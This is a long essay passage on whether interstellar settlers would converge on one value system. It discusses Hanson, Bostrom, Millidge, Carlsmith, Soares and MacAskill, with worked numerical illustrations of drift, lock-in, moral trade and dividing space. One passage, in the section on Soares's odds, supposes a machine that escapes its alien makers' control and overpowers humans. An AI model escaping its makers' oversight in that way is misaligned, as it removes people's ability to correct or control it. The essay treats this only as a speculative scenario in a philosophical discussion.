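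In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says that which settlers' goals and habits prevail will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. In nature, genes cooperate within a body and animals within a group, but on larger scales they mostly compete. If our descendants coordinated no better than that, the selection in his earlier model would have much more scope.

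### Minds without play or feeling

Competition could also change what minds are like inside. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) accepts that evolution may keep producing complex and intelligent things, but denies that these must be things we care about.

He imagines minds that run on computers and can edit themselves. Such a mind could buy a standard accounting module instead of using its own slower faculties, and other modules might handle language or planning. If minds that replace more of their faculties with modules earn more and can afford more copies of themselves, they will spread, until perhaps nothing in them has experiences any longer. The society would then be more intricate than ours but contain nobody whose welfare mattered.

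Outsourcing mental functions would probably make settlers' minds more alike long before it made them unconscious. For example, settlers who disagreed about other things would all buy the translation module that worked best for its price.

In Bostrom's other scenario, people stay conscious but work all the time. Humour, art, dancing and play may have evolved partly as displays that, like a peacock's tail, prove an individual's quality because they are hard to fake. Future minds might prove their abilities using fewer resources by letting an auditor inspect them. Humour would then use up resources without helping anyone get a job or a partner.

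Another invented example shows how a small difference in growth rate can let one lineage dominate. Two lineages start out equal in number. The workers double every generation, while the playful lineage spends a tenth of its resources on play and multiplies by only 1.8. After 100 generations, there are about 38,000 workers for each playful person. The playful lineage has grown in every generation and nobody has attacked it, but it now makes up a tiny share of the population.

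On the total view, that is a disaster if the workers feel nothing. Someone who values variety might be less upset, because one part in 38,000 of a billion galaxies is still about 26,000 galaxies, enough for many kinds of life. But the share keeps shrinking as long as the competition continues, and after 200 generations it would be less than one galaxy.

Bostrom argues that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a coordinated policy that changes which kinds of mind do well. The policy could tax or forbid some ways of reproducing and subsidise lives that contain the things we value. Such a policy would require what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful machine or even a shared moral code that ensured its own enforcement.

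His remedy brings back the single agent that expansion by many settlers was meant to avoid. A singleton could prevent only ruinous competition and otherwise let people live as they liked, or it could subsidise only lives that fit a narrow idea of what is worthwhile. Either way, it would have to act before the settlers scattered, because afterwards no authority could reach them all.

### Would competition make everyone the same?

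Hanson and Bostrom both describe competition as removing whatever doesn't help settlers spread. In his talk, Millidge asks why it hasn't done this already. He is interested in a future with trillions of AI systems, none of them dominant, and draws his evidence from plankton. The ocean contains many plankton species, even though they compete fiercely for sunlight in water that is much the same everywhere. Under those conditions, one might expect a single species to drive out all the others.

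Millidge gives several explanations. An organism with limited energy can't be the best at everything, so it specialises. Each successful species also creates opportunities for others, such as species that eat it. Most importantly, the more common a strategy becomes, the greater the advantage of specialising in beating it. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. For example, if nearly all settlers launch fast, thinly armoured seeds, a settler who learns to ambush those seeds will do well, and so might one whose seeds are slow but hard to break.

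This is good evidence that competition can preserve many kinds of competitor. It is weaker evidence that competition can preserve many values, because plankton presumably don't have any. A galaxy could contain ten thousand types of mind, including racers, ambushers and scavengers, and still have only one value system if they all valued nothing but growth.

Millidge thinks competition can also preserve recognisably human values, because it produced them. Affection helps animals cooperate, curiosity and play help them learn, and anger deters cheats. He expects similar values to emerge elsewhere under certain conditions. Agents need roughly equal power, so that a coalition can stop any one of them from dictating to the rest. They also have to gain from trade, communicate well and remember who cheated. And they mustn't be too clever. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they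 can't work out, case by case, when stealing would benefit them, and an agent that could work this out might not need the rule.

Settlers around the same star could meet all these conditions, but settlers in different galaxies couldn't. If they were 4 million light-years apart, exchanging a complaint and an apology would take 8 million years. Hanson's frontier is probably even worse for cooperation. Its colonists leave as soon as they can, so they seldom deal with the same neighbours twice and have less to lose by cheating them than settlers who stay put.

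Commenters on the talk doubted that cooperation was enough. One pointed out that companies have reputations and keep agreements, but that a world containing only companies would be dead. Another distinguished friends from allies. An ally who helps only because it benefits from helping will stop when the benefit ends, and a mind good enough at strategy could cooperate without affection, just as it could explore without boredom. Millidge answered that competition can produce good things, as it did in human evolution, though it doesn't always. He acknowledged that cooperation between AI systems might leave humans out.

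He also describes how many agents could turn back into one. Ancient empires stopped growing partly because a pharaoh had to send a general, who might try to take the throne. An AI could send a copy of itself instead, so large minds might absorb smaller ones until only one was left, and he doesn't think that could be undone. He expects such a mind to have fairly broad values, since it would have to offer each newcomer a reason to join.

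How broad they were would depend on the terms. One commenter imagined a mind that loves paperclips merging with a weaker one that loves staples. The merged mind would care 99 per cent about paperclips and 1 per cent about staples. But suppose it simply maximised

0.99 × paperclips + 0.01 × staples

and both cost the same to make. It would never make a single staple, because a paperclip would always score higher. The weaker mind should have asked for 1 per cent of the wire.

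### Copying values exactly

Values can also change over a long migration even if no group of settlers outcompetes the others. Each settlement has to pass its values on to the next, and the copy can contain errors. The following numbers are an original illustration, not an estimate by any of these authors.

Suppose that a settlement has a 0.1 per cent chance of miscopying its values each time it founds another. The chance that a lineage remains unchanged after 10,000 steps is 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 0.005 per cent. Now suppose that each new settlement receives three copies, made separately, and goes with the majority wherever they disagree. Its values can change only if at least two copies are wrong, and the chance of that is

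3 × 0.001<sup>2</sup> × 0.999 + 0.001<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.000003

| Copies carried | Chance of a change at each step | Lineages unchanged after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% |
| 3 | About 1 in 330,000 | 97% |
| 5 | About 1 in 100 million | 99.99% |

Values therefore drift with distance if settlers do nothing, but settlers could prevent most of the drift with very little effort. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that each settlement repairs its copies before passing them on. If each step also carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of one accident spoiling all three copies, the share of unchanged lineages would fall from 97 per cent to about 88 per cent.

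Where values did drift, the differences would probably cluster by region, as languages do, rather than scatter randomly. A settlement that miscopied its values early on would pass the mistake to all its descendants, so whole regions would share it. Settlements in neighbouring galaxies might agree about nearly everything but have diverged from those in distant galaxies a billion years earlier.

In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work, could make lock-in feasible for whole institutions. Such AI could preserve detailed descriptions of a wide variety of values, they claim, and run institutions that would probably pursue those values competently for "at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years". Rulers have so far been unable to do this because they grow old and die,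 and because they face rebels, foreign powers and new technologies that favour new ideas. An institution run by AI wouldn't have to age, and it could protect its records with error correction and spare copies in many places.

Storing the values is the easier part of preserving them. Finnveden and his co-authors also consider how an institution could interpret its goals, keep its AI systems loyal to that interpretation, and withstand disasters and hostile outsiders. Even settlements with perfect copies of the same values could interpret them differently. For example, two settlements might share a founding text that tells people to put their children first. If people in both began to copy their own minds, one settlement might decide that a copy is a child and the other that it isn't. Within a few generations, they could have very different laws. A settlement could reduce this danger by storing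 the mind of whoever wrote the text and waking it to ask what the text meant.

These claims are about what technology could make possible, and no one has been able to test them by observing an institution for a million years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a blogger who argues partly from lock-in that this century is unusually important admits that he has treated lock-in in a "pretty hand-wavy" way. Still, lock-in across space might not require a founder to govern the colonies. Sandberg and his co-authors point out that decisions made before launch could still bind colonies that had lost contact with one another, especially if the decisions were self-enforcing.

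Lock-in can preserve variety as well as uniformity, because exact copying keeps whatever differences existed at the start. If a hundred founders each preserved a different value system, all hundred systems could still exist a trillion years later, but no new ones would have appeared.

### When settlers diverge and when they converge

The outcome depends mainly on how much the founders differ, how accurately they copy their values, and how strongly competition rewards speed. The table shows what to expect for value systems, which can vary independently of minds and experiences.

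| Founders | Copying | Competition for space | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alike | Exact | Weak | One value system almost everywhere |
| Different | Exact | Weak | The founders' variety survives, with little added |
| Alike or different | Loose | Weak | Values drift apart from region to region |
| Different | Exact | Strong | The fastest founder takes most of the space |
| Alike or different | Loose | Strong | Values converge on whatever spreads fastest |

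Crawford's hopes fit the third row best. Settlements would need to copy their values loosely enough for them to change, and be safe enough from faster rivals to survive the changes. Slow expansion into territory that others respect would help, as would an agreement, made before anyone left, on how to divide space. But loose copying is risky because values that drift at random needn't drift towards anything good.

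Steps taken to avoid Hanson's race can also make a monoculture more likely. Direct flights and careful copying limit selection, but they carry the founder's values to every galaxy unchanged. If a single founder sent a probe with three accurate copies of a narrow value system to every reachable galaxy, the universe could become nearly uniform even after the founder ceased to exist.

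## One set of good values applied everywhere

Spreading one value system to every galaxy is harder to criticise when its values are broad. Suppose the founder is a council of thoughtful people who value happiness, friendship, knowledge, honesty, beauty and freedom. They spend centuries refining this list and deciding how much weight each item deserves before settling all of reachable space. Unlike in the earlier cases, nobody has to replay one video game for ever or give up grief, and most people would probably prefer the council's civilisation to any of those.

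Step 3 of the argument applies only if an agent's values give no weight to variety, and the council's values might give variety a lot of weight. A single value system would then apply everywhere but lead to many kinds of mind and experience. However, the council may still have left something out or weighed something slightly wrongly, and it would repeat that mistake in every galaxy.

### Small differences pushed to extremes

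In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky worried about minds that share almost all human values but lack one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, asks whether the same reasoning applies between two humans. If strong optimisation for slightly different values produces a world worthless by our standards, then a universe optimised for your neighbour's values might be worthless to you.

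The reasoning rests on a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people make it their target. In this version, called extremal Goodhart, two measures rise and fall together across ordinary outcomes, but stop doing so when somebody searches a much larger range of outcomes for the highest score on one of them.

For example, suppose Ann judges ways of life by how much pleasure they contain, and Ben judges them by how much friendship they contain.

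| Way of life | Ann's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| Living alone with few visitors | 2 | 1 |
| A village of acquaintances | 5 | 4 |
| A house shared with close friends | 8 | 7 |
| Artificial bliss in solitude | 1,000 | 0 |
| Permanently shared thoughts, without pleasure | 0 | 1,000 |

While only the first three options are possible, Ann and Ben rank them the same way and both choose the shared house. They could live there for fifty years without finding out that their values differ. Once technology makes the last two possible, Ann chooses solitary bliss, Ben chooses shared thoughts, and each scores the other's choice at zero. Their values haven't changed. Pleasure and friendship used to go together because Ann got most of her pleasure from her friends, but with the new options they no longer do.

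In the worst case, a top score on one measure is no guide to the score on the other. The expected score on the other is then about that of a random arrangement of matter, which is usually dust.

Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines around San Francisco. The lines share a stretch of track, so it doesn't matter which train you take until they split and head to opposite sides of the map. Utilitarians and religious moralists agree that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But in Alexander's caricature of the extremes, utilitarians would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and religious moralists would have everyone singing hymns inside giant jewelled cubes.

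Even people with similar values can diverge in this way. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They may read the same blogs and think alike, but with unlimited power the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second would be content to leave it empty. Carlsmith wonders whether classical utilitarians might then split again over which state is the best pleasure, with each faction seeing little value in the state the others chose.

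### Leaving something out or getting it slightly wrong

Carlsmith reports a reply from Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, that Yudkowsky's examples are all rather specific ways of being "slightly different". The mind in each example completely lacks something, such as boredom or consciousness, rather than giving it a little too much or too little weight.

An original example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a good future needs ten things, and its value is

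V = (x₁ × x₂ × … × x₁₀)<sup>1/10</sup>

where each x is the share of resources that goes to one of them. The best plan gives each a tenth. If the council mistakenly gives 15 per cent to one and 5 per cent to another, the future still achieves about 97 per cent of its possible value. If the council leaves one out altogether, the value is zero.

This is reassuring about a council that has spent centuries checking its list, but less so about an agent whose designers forgot something. Yudkowsky also makes the broader claim that if you had an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and began to alter it, the value of the resulting future would fall rapidly. That would be right if values were like computer code, where one wrong character can stop a program from running, but they may be more like a recipe, where small changes usually do little harm.

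Nobody has shown which comparison fits human values better. Carlsmith doesn't treat extremal Goodhart as proof that values must be exactly right, and he thinks anyone relying on it needs to say much more about when and why the measures diverge.

### Nobody left to trust

If small differences in values are enough to ruin the future, many humans would ruin it too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy for the best experience to repeat forever, or for people to live in machines that simulate a wonderful life. By Yudkowsky's standard, their ideal universe would contain almost nothing of value. People also tend to care most about themselves and their families. Two complete egoists could agree on everything except whose happiness matters, and each would still hate the universe the other built.

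If I follow this reasoning to its end, I should trust nobody but myself, and only as I am now, since reading a book or falling in love might leave me with slightly different values. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion and is careful not to attribute it to Yudkowsky. He expects that many people would do far better with the universe than a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips.

He also thinks the test is strange, because nobody has ever had to ask whether a neighbour could be trusted to rearrange every galaxy without interference. People with different values get on partly because they share some norms, but also because laws, incentives and rival powers stop any one of them from taking over. On this view, the council is a problem more because nobody else has any power than because its values are wrong.

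A commenter on Carlsmith's essay gave another reason for doubt. If every additional agent with different values made the future worse for me, every birth would be bad news. Yet I am probably better off on an Earth with 8 billion people than on one with 800 million, even though my share of power is smaller. The example works because people near one another can trade and learn from each other. Agents in a distant galaxy who will never send me a message can't offset their different values with those benefits.

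Dividing power isn't enough to make the future good either. Carlsmith imagines a universe full of agents who trade and fight over paperclips, staples and drawing pins. This universe has more value systems than one with a single paperclip maximiser, but it is hard to call it much better.

### Rough odds for humans and aliens

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, tried to put odds on how different settlers would use the universe. He sorted futures into seven categories. The last column of the table gives his odds, converted to percentages, for humans who never build superintelligent machines and are not disturbed by aliens.

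| Category | What it means | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 14% |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling space with glorious human civilisations | 68% |
| Pretty Good | At least as good as filling space with typical fairly happy lives of 2022 | 3% |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 7% |
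| Unconscious Meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 7% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | About 0 |

Soares warns that these numbers are unstable and off the cuff. They also assume that people can always leave, which matters for homogenisation. If dissatisfied groups can leave and try a new kind of society whenever an old one decays, he expects some of them to do well eventually. He sees a big chance that, without that freedom, humanity would fall into a bad state and stay there.

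He still thinks the human future in the table would be a tragedy compared with what people could achieve with a friendly superintelligence. He also doubts that aliens would leave such humans alone. He estimates a 50 per cent chance that evolved aliens would overpower them, a 30 per cent chance that a machine that had escaped its alien makers' control would do so, and a 20 per cent chance that humans would keep their part of the universe. Including all three possibilities, his odds for the first six categories are roughly 1 : 5 : 7 : 5 : 14 : 1.

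Subtracting the human share gives a rough idea of what he expects from aliens or their machines. About half of the futures they control would be Unconscious Meh, about a quarter would be Pretty Good, and at most a few per cent would be utopias of either kind. Aliens by themselves would presumably do better, since he expects runaway machines to do worse than living species.

The odds are no more reliable than the guesses behind them, including a guess that most advanced aliens have no conscious experience. They also depend on whose idea of value defines the categories. One reader gave up filling in the table because it wasn't clear whose values to use. A person who thought endless copies of the happiest mind were ideal would move many futures from one row to another.

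### Welcoming strangers without giving them everything

Soares expects alien futures to range from worthless to wonderful. At one end, a species turns its galaxies into uninteresting structures that nobody experiences. At the other, it likes things no human would have thought of liking, but humans would be right to celebrate the difference. He guesses that more species are near the good end.

He guesses that the most common type is a species that is admirable but has no experiences at all. He finds it plausible that people would, on reflection, prefer a universe containing such creatures to an empty one if the creatures had a remarkable history and a wildly strange culture, and made fascinating company. Someone who accepts the total view would see no value in these creatures beyond the enjoyment humans got from talking to them.

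He would therefore be pleased to meet aliens, even though humanity would end up with fewer galaxies. He imagines ant-like people who would gladly kill humans and lay eggs in their corpses, and who trade only because humans are too well defended. Humans could be fond of them anyway. He thinks kindness to strangers is a human value that people can keep even if the strangers don't return it.

But Soares wouldn't give away space just to make the shares equal. If humans had three times as much of the universe as the ant people, giving them a third of the human share would leave both sides with the same amount. He thinks this would usually be a mistake, because most of the value in the shared universe would come from the humans and from contact between the two species. He doesn't think being open to other ways of life means averaging everyone's preferences. A person who gave equal weight to every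 possible goal would have no reason to prefer a thriving alien civilisation to a galaxy of paperclips.

One reader questioned whether meeting aliens could be better than having the universe to ourselves. If we wanted alien company, we could simulate evolution until some appeared and give them as much space as we liked. We could also avoid any that would want to harm us.

That seems right for a civilisation whose values are already complete. But a civilisation that chose its own neighbours would choose them by its own values, so it would get only the kinds of strangeness it already liked. Aliens it hadn't chosen might care about something it had overlooked. The council can't rule out such an oversight, however long it has worked on its list.

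### How much a good future could miss

A future with no obvious flaws could still be far worse than it might have been. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) supposes, for illustration, that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century without a catastrophe that destroys nearly all the future's value, and that if it does survive, the future will be 10 per cent as good as the best one it could feasibly achieve. He says both numbers are close to his own views.

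| Situation | Chance of survival | Value if we survive | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Survival is certain | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Survivors achieve the best future | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Making survival certain gains 2 percentage points, while making sure survivors flourish gains 72, or 36 times as much. Raising the value of a surviving future from 10 to 12.5 per cent would be as good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

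The comparison depends heavily on the 10 per cent figure. If surviving futures were already 80 per cent as good as possible, both improvements would gain 16 points. MacAskill is also comparing the sizes of the two problems, not how easy they are to solve. He thinks the difficulty of making good futures better is the strongest argument against his approach, and he concludes only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

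The figure might be so low because people imagining utopia often picture a society like their own with its worst faults removed and more of what they already want. MacAskill suspects that the step from today's world to that utopia could be small compared with the step from there to the best feasible future.

Low figures also arise if value is the product of several factors, as he and Moorhouse discuss. If there were ten factors and a civilisation got each of them 80 per cent right, it would achieve 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11 per cent, of the possible value. The formula for the council's ten goods takes a tenth root, which reduces the effect of mistakes. Without it, the council's small error in dividing its resources would leave 75 per cent of the possible value instead of 97. So even among theories on which values multiply, a small mistake can lose a little value or a lot, and deciding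 between those theories takes an ethical judgement.

### Would people agree in the end?

Perhaps the council doesn't need to get everything right at the start, because people will correct its mistakes as they learn more. MacAskill and Moorhouse define a near-best future as one with at least 90 per cent of the best feasible value, and compare it to an island that an expedition is trying to reach. The ship is more likely to arrive if the island is large or the navigation is good. It may also be enough for a few of the crew to get there in smaller boats.

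Good navigation would mean that society as a whole reached the right moral view and wanted to act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is unlikely to happen by default. People could all agree because they had the same teachers, and all be wrong. They could also be right but not act on it, just as many of us accept that we ought to give more to charity but don't.

Whether people would converge on the right values depends largely on what makes values right. If there are facts about value that hold whatever anyone thinks, people might come to agree on them as geologists came to agree on the age of the Earth. MacAskill's argument doesn't require such facts. Someone who doubts that they exist can take "the right view" to mean whatever they would prefer after ideal reflection. But then the right view might differ from person to person, and agreement would have to come from the similarity of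 human minds.

Carlsmith doesn't think that similarity is enough, and calls convergence among humans a convenient hypothesis that still needs a defence. Yudkowsky argues that failed predictions correct a mind's false beliefs, but that nothing similar corrects its values. Soares adds that the first artificial minds will be messy bundles of conflicting drives, and that their final goals will depend on the details of how they resolve those conflicts. Carlsmith notes that this description seems to fit human minds quite well too.

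People might still agree about how to treat one another without agreeing about everything else. A participant in the discussion of Soares's odds predicted that working out one person's ideal values would lead to the same universe as working out everyone's. He would want his ideal universe to take other people's wishes into account, and his selfish wants would use only a tiny part of it. If most people are like him, it matters much less whose values prevail. Carlsmith has written that he wouldn't be surprised if the futures other humans favoured after reflection were pretty great by his standards.

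### Waiting before settling

The council could postpone settlement until people had thought for longer. MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for a society that can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He suggests that such a society would have very low existential risk, allow many moral views to flourish, keep many futures open and make major decisions thoughtfully. One version is the "long reflection", a period in which humanity makes itself safe and then takes its time over the big questions. He thinks it would be a great mistake to commit to a particular vision now.

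Waiting puts little space out of reach. Each year of delay brings the limit of the reachable universe about one light-year closer. If the fastest probes can reach matter 13 billion light-years away, a delay of a million years shrinks that distance by one part in 13,000 and the reachable volume by about 0.02 per cent. The council would gain overall if a million years of thought improved the future by even one part in 4,000.

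Waiting only works if everyone waits. A few impatient settlers who left early could claim the galaxies first, as in Hanson's race. Preventing this would require an authority that could stop anybody from leaving, which would remove the freedom that Soares considers so important.

A long debate could also reduce the variety of values before the first ship leaves. People who lived under the same institutions and argued with one another for 40,000 generations might lose most of their minority views, and not always because those views were wrong. Other disagreements might survive any amount of thought. Ann and Ben could know every fact about solitary bliss and shared thoughts and still make different choices.

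### Trading between moral views

People who can't agree may still be able to trade. In a moral trade, each side acts in a way that does more good by the other's values than harm by its own. For example, someone who cares most about animals might donate to a poverty charity if a poverty campaigner gives up meat in return.

Suppose two groups own 100 galaxies each. One cares only about total happiness, so it fills its galaxies with copies of the happiest mind. This produces 100 units of happiness and almost no variety. The other cares only about variety and produces 100 units of it, along with 60 units of happiness because some of its many kinds of mind happen to be happy.

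They could instead agree to fill all 200 galaxies with varied lives nearly as happy as the copies. If every 100 galaxies then produced 95 units of happiness and 90 of variety, both groups would be better off by their own standards.

| Arrangement | Total happiness | Total variety |
|---|---|---|
| Each group follows its own plan | 160 | 100 |
| Both adopt the shared plan | 190 | 180 |

One reader of Soares's essay suggested a similar bargain with aliens. If the aliens cared only about the shape of certain molecules, humans could build computers from molecules of that shape. In return, the aliens could run their calculations in a way that produced conscious joy. Each side would get almost everything it wanted throughout the universe, in exchange for a design change it would barely notice.

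These bargains work because a single galaxy can give both sides something they value. Two factions that wanted different forms of hedonium, and saw no value in each other's, would have nothing to gain from a shared plan. Trade also requires each side to have something to offer. As Carlsmith points out, agents with nearly all the power and no concern for anyone else would have little reason to bargain with the weak.

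MacAskill and Moorhouse also raise the problem of threats. The group that values variety could threaten to fill its galaxies with misery unless the other group met its demands. The group that values happiness might well agree, since it most wants to prevent misery. If such threats succeeded, they would reward whoever was most willing to do terrible things, and the victims would have been better off if nobody could bargain.

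### Dividing space

The groups could also divide the universe and leave one another alone. *Stratified Utopia*, an online essay, proposes dividing it by distance, with ordinary human values governing the region near Earth and more exotic values governing the distant galaxies and the far future. The essay suggests that each group could get 99 per cent of what it wants. This is easy to believe when the groups want different things. A person who hopes for a healthy family and a pleasant town has no use for distant galaxies, and someone who wants as many happy minds as possible would lose very little by giving up the Earth.

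Compromise is harder when supporters of both views want the distant galaxies. Suppose each group wants all reachable space and sees no value in what the other would do with it. They can toss a coin for everything or take half each. Whether they should divide the space depends on how the value of a region grows with its size.

| How value grows | Average result of a coin toss | Result of an even split |
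|---|---|---|
| With the square root of resources | 50% of the maximum | 71% of the maximum |
| In proportion to resources | 50% of the maximum | 50% of the maximum |

The 71 per cent is the square root of a half. When value grows with the square root of resources, the first half of the galaxies is worth much more to each view than the second half, so both gain by dividing them. If value instead grows in proportion to resources, each view gets 50 per cent of the possible value on average with or without an even split, so splitting only removes the risk of losing everything.

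More views make the problem worse. With four equal shares, each view gets 50 per cent of its maximum under the square-root rule but only 25 per cent under the proportional one. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half of the best feasible value. By that standard, an even division can satisfy at most four views under the square-root rule and two under the proportional one.

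The same arithmetic applies to a single council that isn't sure which of two views is correct. Suppose it thinks one has a 60 per cent chance of being right and the other 40 per cent. If value grows in proportion to resources, giving all the resources to the likelier view achieves 60 per cent of the maximum on average, compared with 50 per cent for an even split. A council that maximised expected value would therefore create a monoculture despite serious doubts about it.

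With square roots, the council would do best to choose the share x that makes

0.6 × √x + 0.4 × √(1 − x)

as large as possible. The best shares are in proportion to the squares of the two probabilities, so about 69 per cent of space would go to the likelier view and 31 per cent to the other. The average result would be 72 per cent of the maximum. Doubt about values is therefore a good reason to divide space only if additional resources matter less and less, as they eventually do on the Saturation View.

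Division also guarantees variety only between regions. If both views favour a single repeated pattern, the universe will contain two monocultures instead of one.

### Room for bad values

Anyone who proposes to give every value system its own space has to say what happens to the cruel ones. In a later essay in the same series, Carlsmith considers how far tolerance should go. He imagines a liberal society like ours with one extra group, who are kind and law-abiding but like to spend their money on filling their garages and living rooms with boxes of paperclips. Most liberals would consider this the group's own business, like collecting stamps.

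He says much the same about whole civilisations. If you woke up among peaceful aliens who used all their resources to make paperclips, and who had no suffering and very little happiness, he thinks it plausible that you should mostly leave them alone. You might move to another planet, but you shouldn't take over their factories to make something you like better.

This kind of tolerance fits awkwardly with any theory that ranks entire worlds, because such a theory also ranks what other people do in private. On the total view, both a stamp collection and its collector are made of matter that could have been hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible). Carlsmith points out that a sufficiently powerful utilitarian would, at least in theory, have a reason to replace the collectors.

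His own tolerance ends at torture. Parents may not abuse a child in the privacy of their home, and he thinks the same rule should protect digital minds on a home computer. He rejects the view that we should simply satisfy everybody's preferences, partly because some people are sadists. Soares draws a similar line with the Fuzzies, an imaginary species who live in the ant people's territory and are about to be wiped out. He would bargain for the Fuzzies' rights rather than start a war, but he wouldn't agree to care less about them as a compromise with the ant people.

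Cruelty could do great harm even if it were confined to a small part of the universe. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that suffering should count for about 4 to 10 times as much as happiness once we allow for uncertainty about ethics. Suppose that 5 per cent of the universe goes to sadists, who create as much suffering per galaxy as everyone else creates happiness. If suffering counts four times as much, the universe is worth 75 per cent (95 − 20) of what it would be if everyone created happiness. If it counts ten times as much, the universe is worth 45 per cent (95 − 50). The sadists would cancel out all the good elsewhere if they had 20 per cent of the universe in the first case, or about 9 per cent in the second.

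A rule against cruelty would therefore be very valuable, but no authority could enforce it on scattered settlers. The settlers would have to build it into their institutions or values before they left. Every region would then share at least part of one value system.

They would also have to agree on what counts as cruelty. The Super Happies, for instance, thought it cruel of humans to let their children feel pain. A rule that forbade only deliberate torture would still allow a great deal of misery, while one that forbade all avoidable suffering might require every civilisation to abolish grief, embarrassment and unrequited love.
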